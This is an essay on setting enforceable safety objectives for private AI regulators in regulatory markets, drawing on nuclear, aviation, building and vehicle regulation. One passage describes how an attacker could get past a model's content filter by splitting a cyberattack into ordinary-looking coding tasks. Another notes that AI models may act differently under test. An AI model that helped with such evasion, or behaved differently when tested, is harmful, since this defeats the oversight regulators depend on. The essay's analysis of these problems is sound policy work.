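# Setting AI safety objectives that private regulators can enforce

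## How a regulatory market works and what the objective does in it

A regulatory market is a proposed form of regulation in which the government decides what result it wants from an industry and leaves licensed private companies to work out how to get it. Every business in the industry must buy oversight from one of these companies, but can choose which one. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this would work for artificial intelligence. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the AI companies that the scheme would regulate.

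A regulatory market has three actors. The government sets the required outcomes, and licenses and audits private regulators. These regulators, which can be for-profit or non-profit, write detailed requirements and check that their clients meet them. The clients are companies that build or use AI systems, from developers of large language models to banks and car makers.

The safety objective is the outcome that the government specifies, and it can be a metric or a principle. A metric is a quantity with a threshold, such as a maximum accident rate. A principle is a written goal that somebody has to interpret, such as "maintaining public confidence in road safety".

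### One licence from start to finish

Self-driving cars are a running example in Hadfield and Clark's article. The government announces a ceiling on the accident rate. It might also cap traffic congestion, which is sensible because a fleet could keep its accident rate low by driving everywhere at walking pace.

A start-up then applies for a licence to regulate car companies. Before it has any clients, it has to show that its methods would keep them under the ceiling. The licensing office has no accidents to count yet, so it must judge the methods on other grounds. For commercial drones, a comparable case, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) suggests combining quantitative metrics with performance audits, case studies and reviews.

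Once it has the licence, the start-up looks for customers. Car companies must sign a contract with a licensed regulator or face penalties, so they compare regulators on price and on how burdensome their requirements would be. The contract, together with powers the government grants, lets the regulator impose requirements and collect fines. Hadfield and Clark imagine it taking data from the vehicles and using machine learning to spot driving behaviour that raises the risk of an accident. The regulator could then demand a risk assessment from the company, or even build tools that change the car's algorithms directly.

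The government sets a threshold for accidents, and the private regulator sets its own threshold for risky behaviour, such as how late a car brakes. The regulator can change its threshold whenever it learns something new, without the government having to take a position on braking.

The government then audits the regulators by tracking accidents and trying to estimate how much each regulator has contributed to any excess. Estimating a regulator's contribution is harder than counting crashes. A regulator whose clients drive on motorways will have a different record from one whose clients drive in city centres, and a regulator that signs up only companies with safe cars will look excellent even if it has done nothing to make them safer.

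If the regulator fails the audit, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Its clients then have to move to a competitor. This only works if competitors have room for them, so Hadfield and Clark want governments to keep switching easy and perhaps to cap each regulator's share of the market. If one regulator covered most of the cars on the road, revoking its licence would leave those cars without a lawful regulator, and everyone involved would know the government was unlikely to do it.

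Something close to this already exists for lawyers in England and Wales. Since the Legal Services Act of 2007, a government-appointed board has approved the bodies that regulate lawyers, and it can seek to cancel an approval if a body looks likely to fail the Act's objectives. Clark and Hadfield counted nine approved regulators of individual lawyers but found little competition among them. Each regulates a professional title with its own training, so a solicitor who dislikes the solicitors' regulator can't easily become a barrister.

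### The two problems behind the proposal

Hadfield and Clark think the government mostly can't write the safety rules itself, because legislators and officials don't know enough to turn a broad demand into requirements that an engineer could follow. They call this a technical deficit, and they contrast AI with toys. Under Canada's rules, a soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. There is no such test for a "fair" AI system, because statisticians have several measures of fairness and no system can satisfy them all at once.

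The knowledge gap is also wider than it was for earlier technologies. A government laboratory can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that the companies building the leading AI models keep most knowledge about them as trade secrets, and that academics can't afford to train rival models to experiment on.

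Governments can set some numerical requirements for chatbots. A Chinese technical standard for generative AI, for example, requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a bank of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a bank it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how these requirements affect the quality or cost of the systems.

Most Western governments have passed the technical work to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which creates the second problem, the democratic deficit. The engineers on ISO's committees mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards. This matters little when everyone wants the same thing. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, worked out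 safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone wanted to prevent riverboat explosions. But people disagree about how much discrimination to tolerate in a hiring tool, and engineers at a standards body have no mandate to settle that question.

ISO doesn't really fill the technical gap either. Its management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, but leaves the business to decide what fairness means in numbers.

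In a regulatory market, private regulators do the technical work, for which they can raise capital and hire engineers. Elected governments write only the objective, so democratic control depends on it.

Hadfield argues that officials who don't understand AI well enough to write the rules could still supervise the private regulators who write them, because a government can judge an outcome without knowing the right way to achieve it. This is the standard case for regulating by results. The government would also have far fewer bodies to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies in Hadfield and Clark's illustration, and it could demand data from them as a condition of the licence. Hadfield accepts that the government would still need technical staff and that the integrity of the model "rests entirely" on its capacity to regulate the regulators.

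For cars, I'd call this answer persuasive only to the extent that crashes are visible to people who know nothing about neural networks.

Officials can see crashes in that way, but they can't see a small rise in the chance that somebody builds a bioweapon, so there they have to go back to judging methods.

### From drones to frontier models

Hadfield first proposed regulatory markets in a 2017 book about law in a global economy. Clark and Hadfield applied the idea to AI in a preprint dated December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Interest grew after ChatGPT's release, and in April 2024 a workshop in Toronto gathered 33 experts to plan how the scheme might work in practice. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, their report listed clear government goals for safe AI among the things still missing. Clark and Hadfield's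 full article came out in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. By then the idea had led to the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to assess AI systems, and bills such as California's SB 813 had included parts of the scheme.

The core of the regulatory model barely changed between the preprint and the article, but the article's worked example deals with a more important problem, for which an objective is much harder to write. In the preprint, private regulators protect drones against adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make an AI model misread it, and an inspector can count how many attacks succeed. In the article, private regulators test the most advanced general-purpose AI models for bioweapons risk, and a panel of experts judges whether the testing warrants "high confidence".

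### Competing on price and not on safety

Both versions claim that private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how far they achieve public goals. Each must meet the government's objective to hold a licence, so a car company that chooses the cheapest regulator should still get the required level of safety.

This is best read as a claim about a minimum standard. Clark and Hadfield suggest that drone regulators might advertise safety gains over their rivals, or earn a period of exclusive access to part of the market as a reward for raising standards. Regulators can compete above the minimum without harm, but the scheme fails if they compete by falling below it. A regulator paid by its clients has a reason to fall slightly short of the objective if the government can't tell the difference, because doing so lets it cut its prices.

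Hadfield and Clark expect rival regulators to help by exposing cheats. Rivals may well do so, but an official needs a specific claim to investigate, such as that a competitor's clients crash more often than the licence allows. A general claim that the competitor is less careful is not enough, because every company thinks that about its competitors.

The government uses the objective for three purposes, and each makes different demands on the wording. The first is to decide which applicants get a licence, before they have any results. The second is to identify which regulators are failing, which requires separating a regulator's influence from its clients' own habits and luck. The third is to justify revoking a licence. A regulator about to lose its whole business will hire lawyers, and the government will need to show them which requirement it breached.

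The regulation of American credit rating agencies shows what happens to that last job without an objective. A 2006 law let the Securities and Exchange Commission suspend an agency that lacked the resources to produce sound ratings. But Clark and Hadfield recount that it also barred the Commission from regulating the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. An agency could therefore misrate many bonds without breaching the law.

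Even supporters of regulatory markets can propose grounds for revocation that aren't tied to outcomes. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, list three good reasons to take away an IVO's licence: its plan proves misleading, it loses its independence, or new technology makes its methods obsolete. Their list does not include harm caused by the systems the IVO verified.

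### What makes an objective precise enough

To do these jobs, an objective needs five parts: the harm to prevent, the measure of that harm, the threshold, the evidence that will show whether a regulator has met the objective, and the party it binds. Hadfield and Clark give a "reasonably low incidence of accidents" as an example of a principle for self-driving cars. The table compares this principle with the Canadian toy rule.

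| Part | "Reasonably low incidence of accidents" | Canada's toy-fabric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Accidents, of any severity | A soft toy catching fire |
| Measure | Incidence, with no unit | Time to ignite and speed of the flame |
| Threshold | "Reasonably low" | Fails if it ignites within 1 second and burns 127 mm in 7 seconds or less |
| Evidence | None given | Fabric samples held at 45 degrees to a flame |
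| Party bound | None given | In effect, whoever sells the toy |

Each gap in the middle column gives a failing regulator a way to dispute that it has failed. If the harm is undefined, a regulator whose clients have had several fatal crashes can point to how few minor collisions they have had. If the unit is unspecified, the regulator can choose the one that favours it. For example, a taxi fleet that drives all day looks dangerous when accidents are counted per vehicle, but much safer when they are counted per kilometre. The missing threshold is easier to supply, and Hadfield suggests that accident rates should fall below those of human drivers.

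Evidence is easy to forget because an objective can sound complete without it. Hadfield proposes that an AI hiring tool should not produce a disparate impact that would violate Title VII, the American law against employment discrimination, "if litigated fully and fairly". The harm is clear and the threshold is established law, but the evidence is the verdict in a lawsuit that nobody has brought. The licensing office would have to guess the verdict or choose a statistical substitute for it.

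In Hadfield's account, the government's outcomes are criteria for licensing and overseeing private regulators, who then write the requirements that developers must meet. The outcomes do not bind developers directly. Suppose the ceiling is 2 accidents per million kilometres and a regulator has two clients (the numbers are invented). The first drives 90 million kilometres with 90 accidents. The second drives 10 million with 60, which is three times the ceiling. Together they have 150 accidents over 100 million kilometres, or 1.5 per million. The regulator passes if the ceiling applies to its clients as a group but fails if it applies to each of them, and "accident rates below human drivers" doesn't specify which.

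Even the toy rule is not enough to license a private regulator, because it only determines whether one toy passes. The government would also have to decide how many toys from the regulator's clients may fail, over what period, and who picks the samples.

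## Performance, design and management standards

Canada's toy-fabric rule is a performance standard, which sets the required result and leaves the method open. A toymaker can use any fabric as long as the samples don't burn too fast. Canada could instead have set a design standard, which specifies the method, component or feature, by publishing a list of permitted fabrics. Or it could have set a management standard by requiring each toymaker to study how its toys might catch fire, write a plan to prevent it and follow the plan. This standard would not have needed any numbers.

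*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) traces regulating by results to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make the walls of a house solid and a ship tight. The article summarises a 2002 workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies, so many of its points are the opinions of unnamed participants. Those participants saw performance and design standards as the ends of a spectrum, and many rules combine them. American passenger train cars, for example, must be designed to absorb part of the impact of a crash and must also absorb a set amount in crash tests.

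Regulators have used management standards in many industries. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) lists Australian workplaces, American mines and British railways among the examples. Regulators in these fields seem to have arrived at the idea separately.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 study by the US National Academies, classifies rules by whether they specify means or ends, and by whether they address one cause of a harm (micro) or the whole risk (macro).

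| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Design standard | Performance standard |
| Macro | Management standard | General duty to avoid the harm, or liability for causing it |

A macro-ends rule holds a firm responsible for the harm without giving it a test to pass beforehand. Hadfield and Clark use "performance-based regulation" for both kinds of ends. Some of the objectives they suggest, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety, are much closer to a general duty than to the toy rule.

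### One hazard, three rules

Suppose a government worries that a general-purpose model will give people usable help with a cyberattack, such as working code for breaking into a hospital's network. It could write the rule in any of the three forms. The wording and figures below are invented.

| | Design standard | Performance standard | Management standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Run every request and answer through a filter that blocks code for breaking into computers | Give usable help on no more than 1 percent of 1,000 test requests for help with an attack | Assess how attackers could use the model, write a plan to reduce the risk, and follow it |
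| What the government must know | Which filters work, and when attackers have learned to beat them | Which requests matter, what counts as usable, and how much is tolerable | What a competent plan looks like |
| What a verifier must observe | The filter, running | The model's answers, with experts to judge whether the code would work | The plan, the records and the staff |
| How an unsafe firm complies | Installs the filter and ignores whatever gets past it | Blocks the kinds of request in the test and neglects the rest | Writes a plan that tolerates a high risk, and follows it |

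The design rule is the easiest to check, but it goes out of date quickly. An attacker who can't get a whole program past the filter might split the job into twenty ordinary-looking coding tasks and combine the results, and the developer would still be complying with the rule. Coglianese and colleagues describe a partial remedy, an equivalency clause, which lets a firm skip the prescribed method if it can show that its own works as well. Someone must then measure how well both methods work, so the government still needs a performance test.

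The performance rule needs a definition of "usable", which is hard to write because companies attack their own networks to find weak points, using much the same code that criminals use. The unit of measurement matters too, because a threshold set per request does little to stop an attacker who keeps asking. Suppose a model passes the test by giving usable help on only 0.8 percent of requests. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who asks 300 times has a 1 − 0.992³⁰⁰ chance of getting help at least once, or about 91 percent.

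The management rule requires the least knowledge from the government but gives the verifier the least to check against. One developer's plan might allow usable help on 1 request in 1,000, while another's allows it on 1 in 10. If both developers follow their plans, the verifier has to pass both, even if one model helps attackers a hundred times as often.

### When a performance standard works

Coglianese and colleagues argue that a performance standard depends on the government's ability to specify the result, measure it and keep monitoring it.

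Rules for plants beside a railway track illustrate the problem of deciding how specific a standard should be. A regulator could require the railway to control the plants so that they don't become a fire hazard or block the view. Or it could require the railway to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can enforce the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but dry brush four feet away can still burn. The looser rule covers the real danger but leaves the inspector and the railway to argue about what a fire hazard is. According to the workshop participants, inspectors who are used to checklists can feel uncomfortable exercising so much discretion, and companies can feel uncomfortable being subject to it.

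Regulators also need evidence to set a tight threshold. To set a sensible limit on a pollutant, officials need to know how much illness each dose causes, and sometimes they don't. The 1 percent limit in the cyberattack rule would be arbitrary without similar data on how the number of successful attacks depends on a model's rate of usable answers.

The workshop also distinguished results that a regulator can measure from results that it has to predict. A monitor in a smokestack can record emissions continuously. Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to measure their rate that way, so engineers estimate it with computer models. These models can't include every scenario, and they rest on assumptions about things like how people react to a fire alarm. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company, without necessarily lying, builds or reads its model in a way that makes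 its own plans look safe. As the models get more complicated, fewer people can challenge them, so the government either relies on outside experts or accepts the company's analysis too readily.

Other participants defended prediction. They pointed to probabilistic risk assessment, a method of listing the ways something could go wrong and estimating the probability and consequences of each. Some thought it most valuable when data is scarce, because an agency has to make a decision anyway and may as well be systematic. They also noted that a design standard can hide the same uncertainty. A government can prescribe a particular valve without anyone having worked out how safe it makes the plant.

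Cyberattack risk is harder to measure than smokestack emissions but easier to measure than the risk of a nuclear meltdown. A verifier can measure how often a model answers test questions, and cyberattacks are common enough to count. But it's hard to know how many of those attacks a model made possible, and attackers have no reason to disclose this.

This depends partly on how far the rule is from its final aim. A government can limit what a factory discharges, or it can demand a clean river. People want the clean river, but each factory controls only its own discharges, so when the river is dirty every factory can blame the others. A limit on discharges makes each factory's responsibility clear but may still leave the river dirty. Private regulators would have the same dispute over responsibility if the government judged them by the national number of cyberattacks.

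Participants thought design standards might be preferable where a mistake would be very serious and existing technology was known to work well. That is a reasonable argument for prescribing a proven aircraft component. It is a much weaker argument for prescribing a filter for AI models, because no filter has nearly as good a record, even though a mistake may be just as serious.

All this rests mostly on reasoning and experience, because there was very little data. Coglianese and colleagues searched the academic literature, asked the participants and put out a request on an international mailing list, but found no systematic study comparing the effects of performance standards with those of other rules. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese still considered the case for performance-based rules largely theoretical. Regulatory markets rely on the same theory,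 so the failures of performance standards deserve some attention.

### A leaky wall and a clean test

New Zealand moved to a performance-based building code under its Building Act of 1991. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, and builders could choose how. Over the next decade, many built houses with smooth, sealed cladding, narrow eaves or none, and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding, couldn't drain or dry out, and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost about NZ$11.3 billion.

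"Undue dampness" describes the right outcome, and a homeowner with rotten walls could easily recognise it. But inspectors had to apply the phrase to new, dry houses, and it didn't help them predict whether the walls would leak in five years' time.

In a 2003 article subtitled *The Saga of Leaky Buildings*, the political scientist Peter May treated the episode mainly as a failure of accountability. The code gave builders and inspectors a lot of freedom without making anyone properly answerable for the result. Owners could also hire a private certifier instead of using the local council, which makes the case uncomfortably close to a regulatory market. However, the certifiers applied the government's code and didn't write their own requirements.

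Volkswagen's diesel cars broke a far more precise rule. The United States limited nitrogen oxide emissions to 0.07 grams per mile, and officials had a standard laboratory test for measuring them. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using a defeat device, software that recognised the test from clues such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls in full during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

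A tighter limit wouldn't have helped, because the cars would have met that one in the laboratory too. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A licensing office could do something similar by sampling a model's behaviour in normal use, without telling the developer when. It would have an extra reason to do so, because an AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody has programmed it to.

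New Zealand could have made its rule checkable by requiring builders to spray a sample wall with water and measure how damp the frame got. Inspectors could then have checked a number before anyone moved in, instead of arguing about what counted as "undue". But careless builders would have had a reason to build the sample better than the actual walls. An objective for private regulators therefore needs a result that someone can measure early enough to act on, and a way to check that the result holds when nobody has prepared for the test.

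### Results for the regulator, methods for the developer

In ordinary performance-based regulation, the government sets the result and the regulated company chooses the method. A regulatory market gives that choice to the private regulator, and Hadfield and Clark call this the model's "central innovation". The private regulator must meet a performance standard but can impose any kind of rule on its clients.

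In their banking example, a private regulator might require banks to protect customers' data with differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random noise so that nobody can identify an individual. The regulator could prescribe the exact algorithm, which would be a design standard. Or it could let each bank propose its own technique and then test whether it protects the data, which is closer to a performance standard.

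This arrangement helps when design standards go out of date. Suppose a private regulator prescribes a filter to meet the 1 percent limit on usable help with cyberattacks. When attackers learn to beat the filter, the regulator has to prescribe a better one, because its licence depends on meeting the limit.

The workshop participants noted that a small firm may also prefer clear instructions to the expense of working out its own way to meet a target. When a regulator sets only a target, trade associations and standards bodies often supply the instructions in codes of practice, which are voluntary in theory but can become the new prescriptive rules. American makers of aviation software, for instance, can satisfy the regulator by following DO-178C, a detailed private standard. In a regulatory market, a small AI developer could sign up with a regulator that gives detailed instructions, and a large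 one could pick a regulator that leaves more decisions to the developer's engineers.

The government still has to decide whose methods to trust. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that all aim to make facial recognition work comparably well for different demographic groups. Three audit companies' training data, three run statistical tests on systems in operation, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge sample cases. One country licenses all seven. Another rejects the panels, and a third rejects the data audits because it doubts that representative data is enough to make a system fair.

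These are sensible decisions about methods. But if the countries had reliable figures on how well each regulator's clients performed for each group, they wouldn't need an opinion on training data.

One workshop participant raised a related worry, that a government which has to monitor every firm's performance could end up "essentially running everything again". Having fewer bodies to oversee makes this less likely, but it doesn't make the result easier to measure. If nobody can measure usable help with cyberattacks, a private regulator can collect plans from its clients, write its own plan for reviewing them, and send that to the government. The regulator and its clients would all have complied with a requirement, but nobody would know whether the plans reduced that help.

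### The argument for regulating management

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that governments should rely mainly on management standards for AI. Coglianese is the legal scholar who helped write up the 2002 workshop, and Colton Crum is a computer scientist. They use "guardrails" to mean fixed rules about designs or results. A leash allows more movement but only works if someone keeps hold of it. In their proposal, the developer's own staff do this, under a legal duty to keep looking for risks.

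Their main argument is that AI systems vary too much for regulators to generalise about them, as they must to write rules. Generalising requires a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons regulators understand. Car brakes fit this description. AI systems don't, because their purposes, internal structure, training data and the settings engineers choose during training all differ and keep changing. A harm might come from any of these or from several at once. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain a list of AI risks with more than 1,000 entries.

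Design rules fail for AI because a developer can follow them without preventing the harm. If a government forbids developers to use data about race, for example, a model can still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes, and the ban may make this harder for developers to detect. Coglianese and Crum think performance rules often fail too, because harmful outputs are too many to list, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor.

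Management standards would require each company to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, set procedures for its engineers to follow, and keep checking and revising those procedures. The law could also require adversarial testing and outside audits, and give regulators access to the records. A company with a bad record might face more frequent monitoring or need approval for its plan.

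Coglianese and Crum give the example of a woman killed by a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine what she was or whether the car would hit her, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. But a performance test that included pedestrians in the dark might also have caught the problem. They accept that ordinary performance tests can be used for systems with narrow tasks, such as AI-assisted brakes.

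Their evidence from other industries is more persuasive. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. So a management standard can reduce harm even when the government doesn't tell companies what level to reach. But researchers could discover this only because someone was measuring the pollution and counting the illnesses, and the government needed that data to find out whether the rules worked.

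Without such numbers, it's hard to distinguish a company that takes its plan seriously from one that has only written a convincing plan. Coglianese and Crum want audits because they recognise that companies may just "go through the motions". An auditor can establish that a developer held the meetings and ran the tests described in its plan, but a management standard doesn't provide the technical criteria for judging whether the tests were any good.

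That is Hadfield and Clark's main objection. They point out that almost all Western regulation of AI is already management-based. The European Union's AI Act and the voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both call for developers to identify, assess and reduce risks. Neither specifies in technical terms what counts as a harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Each developer makes those decisions itself, and the auditor checks whether it has followed them.

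As a partial answer, Coglianese and Crum want the government to look at a company's goals as well as its paperwork. For social media, it would ask whether an algorithm only maximises viewing time or is also designed to limit people's exposure to offensive content. They add that mandatory planning forces companies to define harms that nobody has defined before. It probably does, and that is useful when the government does not know where to start. But the company still writes the definition, and it has an obvious interest in choosing one under which its current model already complies.

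Hadfield and Clark are right that a management standard can't serve as the objective in a regulatory market, because it would give the government no independent way to find that a private regulator had failed. But this doesn't prove that a better objective exists, and the argument from variety also applies to their own proposal. If the harmful outputs of a general-purpose model are too many and too vague to list in a law, they are equally hard to list in the conditions of a licence. Private regulators can't set the objective themselves, because the scheme leaves that to the government.

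The disagreement is narrower for a single hazard. Coglianese and Crum allow for specific rules where a risk is well specified, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line number when a user asks how to harm themselves. Hadfield and Clark's worked example for frontier models also covers only one danger, biological weapons. A government could plausibly write a performance standard for help with cyberattacks, test it, argue about the 1 percent figure and revise it. It is much less likely to succeed in writing one for "safe" general-purpose models.

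For dangers the government hasn't thought of yet, it could only require private regulators to have decent procedures for finding them. It would then assess regulators on whether they followed their own plans, and a regulator that had done so might have a good case for keeping its licence even if its clients had just caused a disaster.

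## How nuclear, aviation and vehicle regulators turned an aim into a number

For about thirty years, American nuclear regulators could check whether a plant had followed the rules but couldn't say how safe the rules made it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. Officials made pessimistic assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents, required several layers of protection against them, and judged that a plant that met these requirements posed "no undue risk".

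US nuclear regulators at first relied on judgment and didn't estimate how much risk remained, and until 1975 nobody had a method for doing so. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the long effort to replace that judgment with numbers.

### From "no significant additional risk" to one in two million

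In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within two months the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, recommended setting numerical safety goals, and in October 1980 it proposed a trial set.

Other proposals differed widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted to keep the yearly risk of death for the most exposed person below 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a design target ten thousand times lower. The NRC held two workshops in 1981, published a draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986.

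The policy starts with two principles. People should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other ways of generating electricity. The NRC then gave "significant" a meaning by comparing the plant with risks that people already faced:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
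- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

The NRC needed only national death rates to turn these percentages into probabilities. The figures it uses imply that each year about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents and 2 in 1,000 died of cancer.

- Prompt death: 0.001 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 5×10⁻⁷ a year, or 1 in 2 million
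- Fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2×10⁻³ = 2×10⁻⁶ a year, or 1 in 500,000

The numbers used in the multiplication were disputed. Many people in the industry thought 1 percent, which would have allowed ten times the risk, was more appropriate than 0.1 percent. The NRC conceded that a risk above 0.1 percent wouldn't necessarily be significant.

The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, a circle with 25 times the area of the final version's ten-mile one. Most of the serious exposure would occur within ten miles, so the larger circle would have made a plant look safer by including many people the radiation would barely reach.

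The goals also cover only deaths. Four months before the NRC adopted its policy, the Chernobyl accident contaminated a huge area of land. NRC staff later acknowledged that such contamination could be a major harm to society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for it because their tools for predicting it were too weak. The Commission considered economic damage again after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits.

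### Targets that engineers can calculate

An engineer choosing a cooling pump can't easily work out how it will affect cancer deaths ten miles away. The calculation has three stages: how often the reactor's core is damaged, how much radioactive material then escapes, and how many people it kills. The last stage depends on things like the weather and how quickly people evacuate, so the NRC uses substitute targets for the earlier stages.

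| Level | Target | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | No significant additional risk to individuals | 1986 policy |
| Health objectives | 5×10⁻⁷ a year for prompt death, 2×10⁻⁶ for fatal cancer | 1986 policy, as 0.1 percent of other risks |
| Large early release | Below 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year | Draft guidance of 1997 |
| Core damage | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year | Proposals from 1980 onwards, guidance of the 1990s |

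A large early release is one in which a significant amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to evacuate.

Dividing the health limit by the accident frequency gives the most harm that the substitute targets assume each accident will do. If large early releases happen once in 100,000 years, the risk of prompt death stays under its limit only if each release gives a person within a mile at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, each accident can give the average person within ten miles at most a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer. Somebody has to use a model of how radiation spreads and harms people to show that real accidents would stay within these chances of death. In *Risk Metrics*, a summary of his work for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, White identifies "significant conservatisms" in the substitutes. A reactor could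 therefore miss a substitute target and still meet the health objective.

The NRC's first attempt at a release target failed. Its 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years but didn't define "large". Staff spent several years looking for a definition. By 1993 they had concluded that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, and the Commission let them stop looking.

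The mistake was to choose the number before deciding what to count. For the later target, staff used existing risk studies to estimate how often early releases could happen without exceeding the limit on prompt deaths.

Even with a good target, the result depends on who does the calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, pointed to two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and the same owner. In the original calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculations, it was twice as likely. The advisory committee worried that the methods mainly analysed a plant's design and largely missed how well people ran it.

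### Judging the rules by the whole fleet

The NRC has never made its safety goals a condition of a reactor's licence. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain for that. Instead, it used the goals to judge its own regulations, as its advisory committee had recommended. If plants built and operated under the rules don't meet the goals as a class, the rules need to change. The committee also wanted the NRC to keep estimating the risk at a sample of plants to check whether the goals were being met.

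A government could judge private regulators' rules in much the same way, but the NRC was assessing its own rules. If an estimate is uncertain, the NRC can commission another study and revise a rule later. A licensing office would use the estimate to revoke a private regulator's licence, and a pair of plants like Sequoyah and Watts Bar would make the revocation very hard to defend.

The question of making the numbers binding came up again with Part 53, a new licensing route mainly for advanced reactors. According to the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that opposed the idea, NRC staff argued in September 2021 that the rule needed the health objectives to give reasonable assurance of adequate protection. *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (Stein, 2022) made the institute's case against using them as a metric. The NRC later deleted the draft paragraph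 that would have written the numbers into law, reasoning that the goals apply to the industry generally and not to particular plants.

The final rule took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). The rule's section on *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires an applicant to use "comprehensive risk metrics" and to meet objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC, but it gives no number. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, quotes the NRC's explanation that operators don't have to continuously demonstrate that they meet these objectives.

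Part 53 is still a change, because applicants must now use some overall measure of risk. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called such a requirement a departure from the NRC's earlier practice. But the numerical limits remain in guidance. Under an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020, developers of new reactor types should keep the total risk below 5×10⁻⁷ and 2×10⁻⁶ a year. The 1986 policy behind those figures has never changed.

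### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators use a number to approve individual designs. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which means it is not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type (European wording, reproduced by the aviation training company Sassofia, 2024). The number is an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

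The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every ten million flight hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that, so they set a goal of less than one in ten million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the goal equally among them:

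10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Only the first step comes from accident records. Regulators assumed a round number of one hundred possible failures, and if they had assumed a thousand, they would have had to require each failure to be ten times rarer.

Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. A type of failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would happen 0.075 times on average, so it probably wouldn't happen at all. But a hundred such types of failure would cause seven or eight accidents on average. A limit on each type controls the total only if the aircraft doesn't have many more of them than regulators assumed when they set the limit.

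Engineers can't wait a billion hours to check the number, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. The calculation doesn't hold if a single fire could destroy both systems, because their failures would not be independent.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore doesn't rely on the number alone. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers had to assume that any single part could fail, however unlikely the failure, and show that the aircraft could still land safely. This is more like a design standard, and it protects passengers when someone misjudges a probability.

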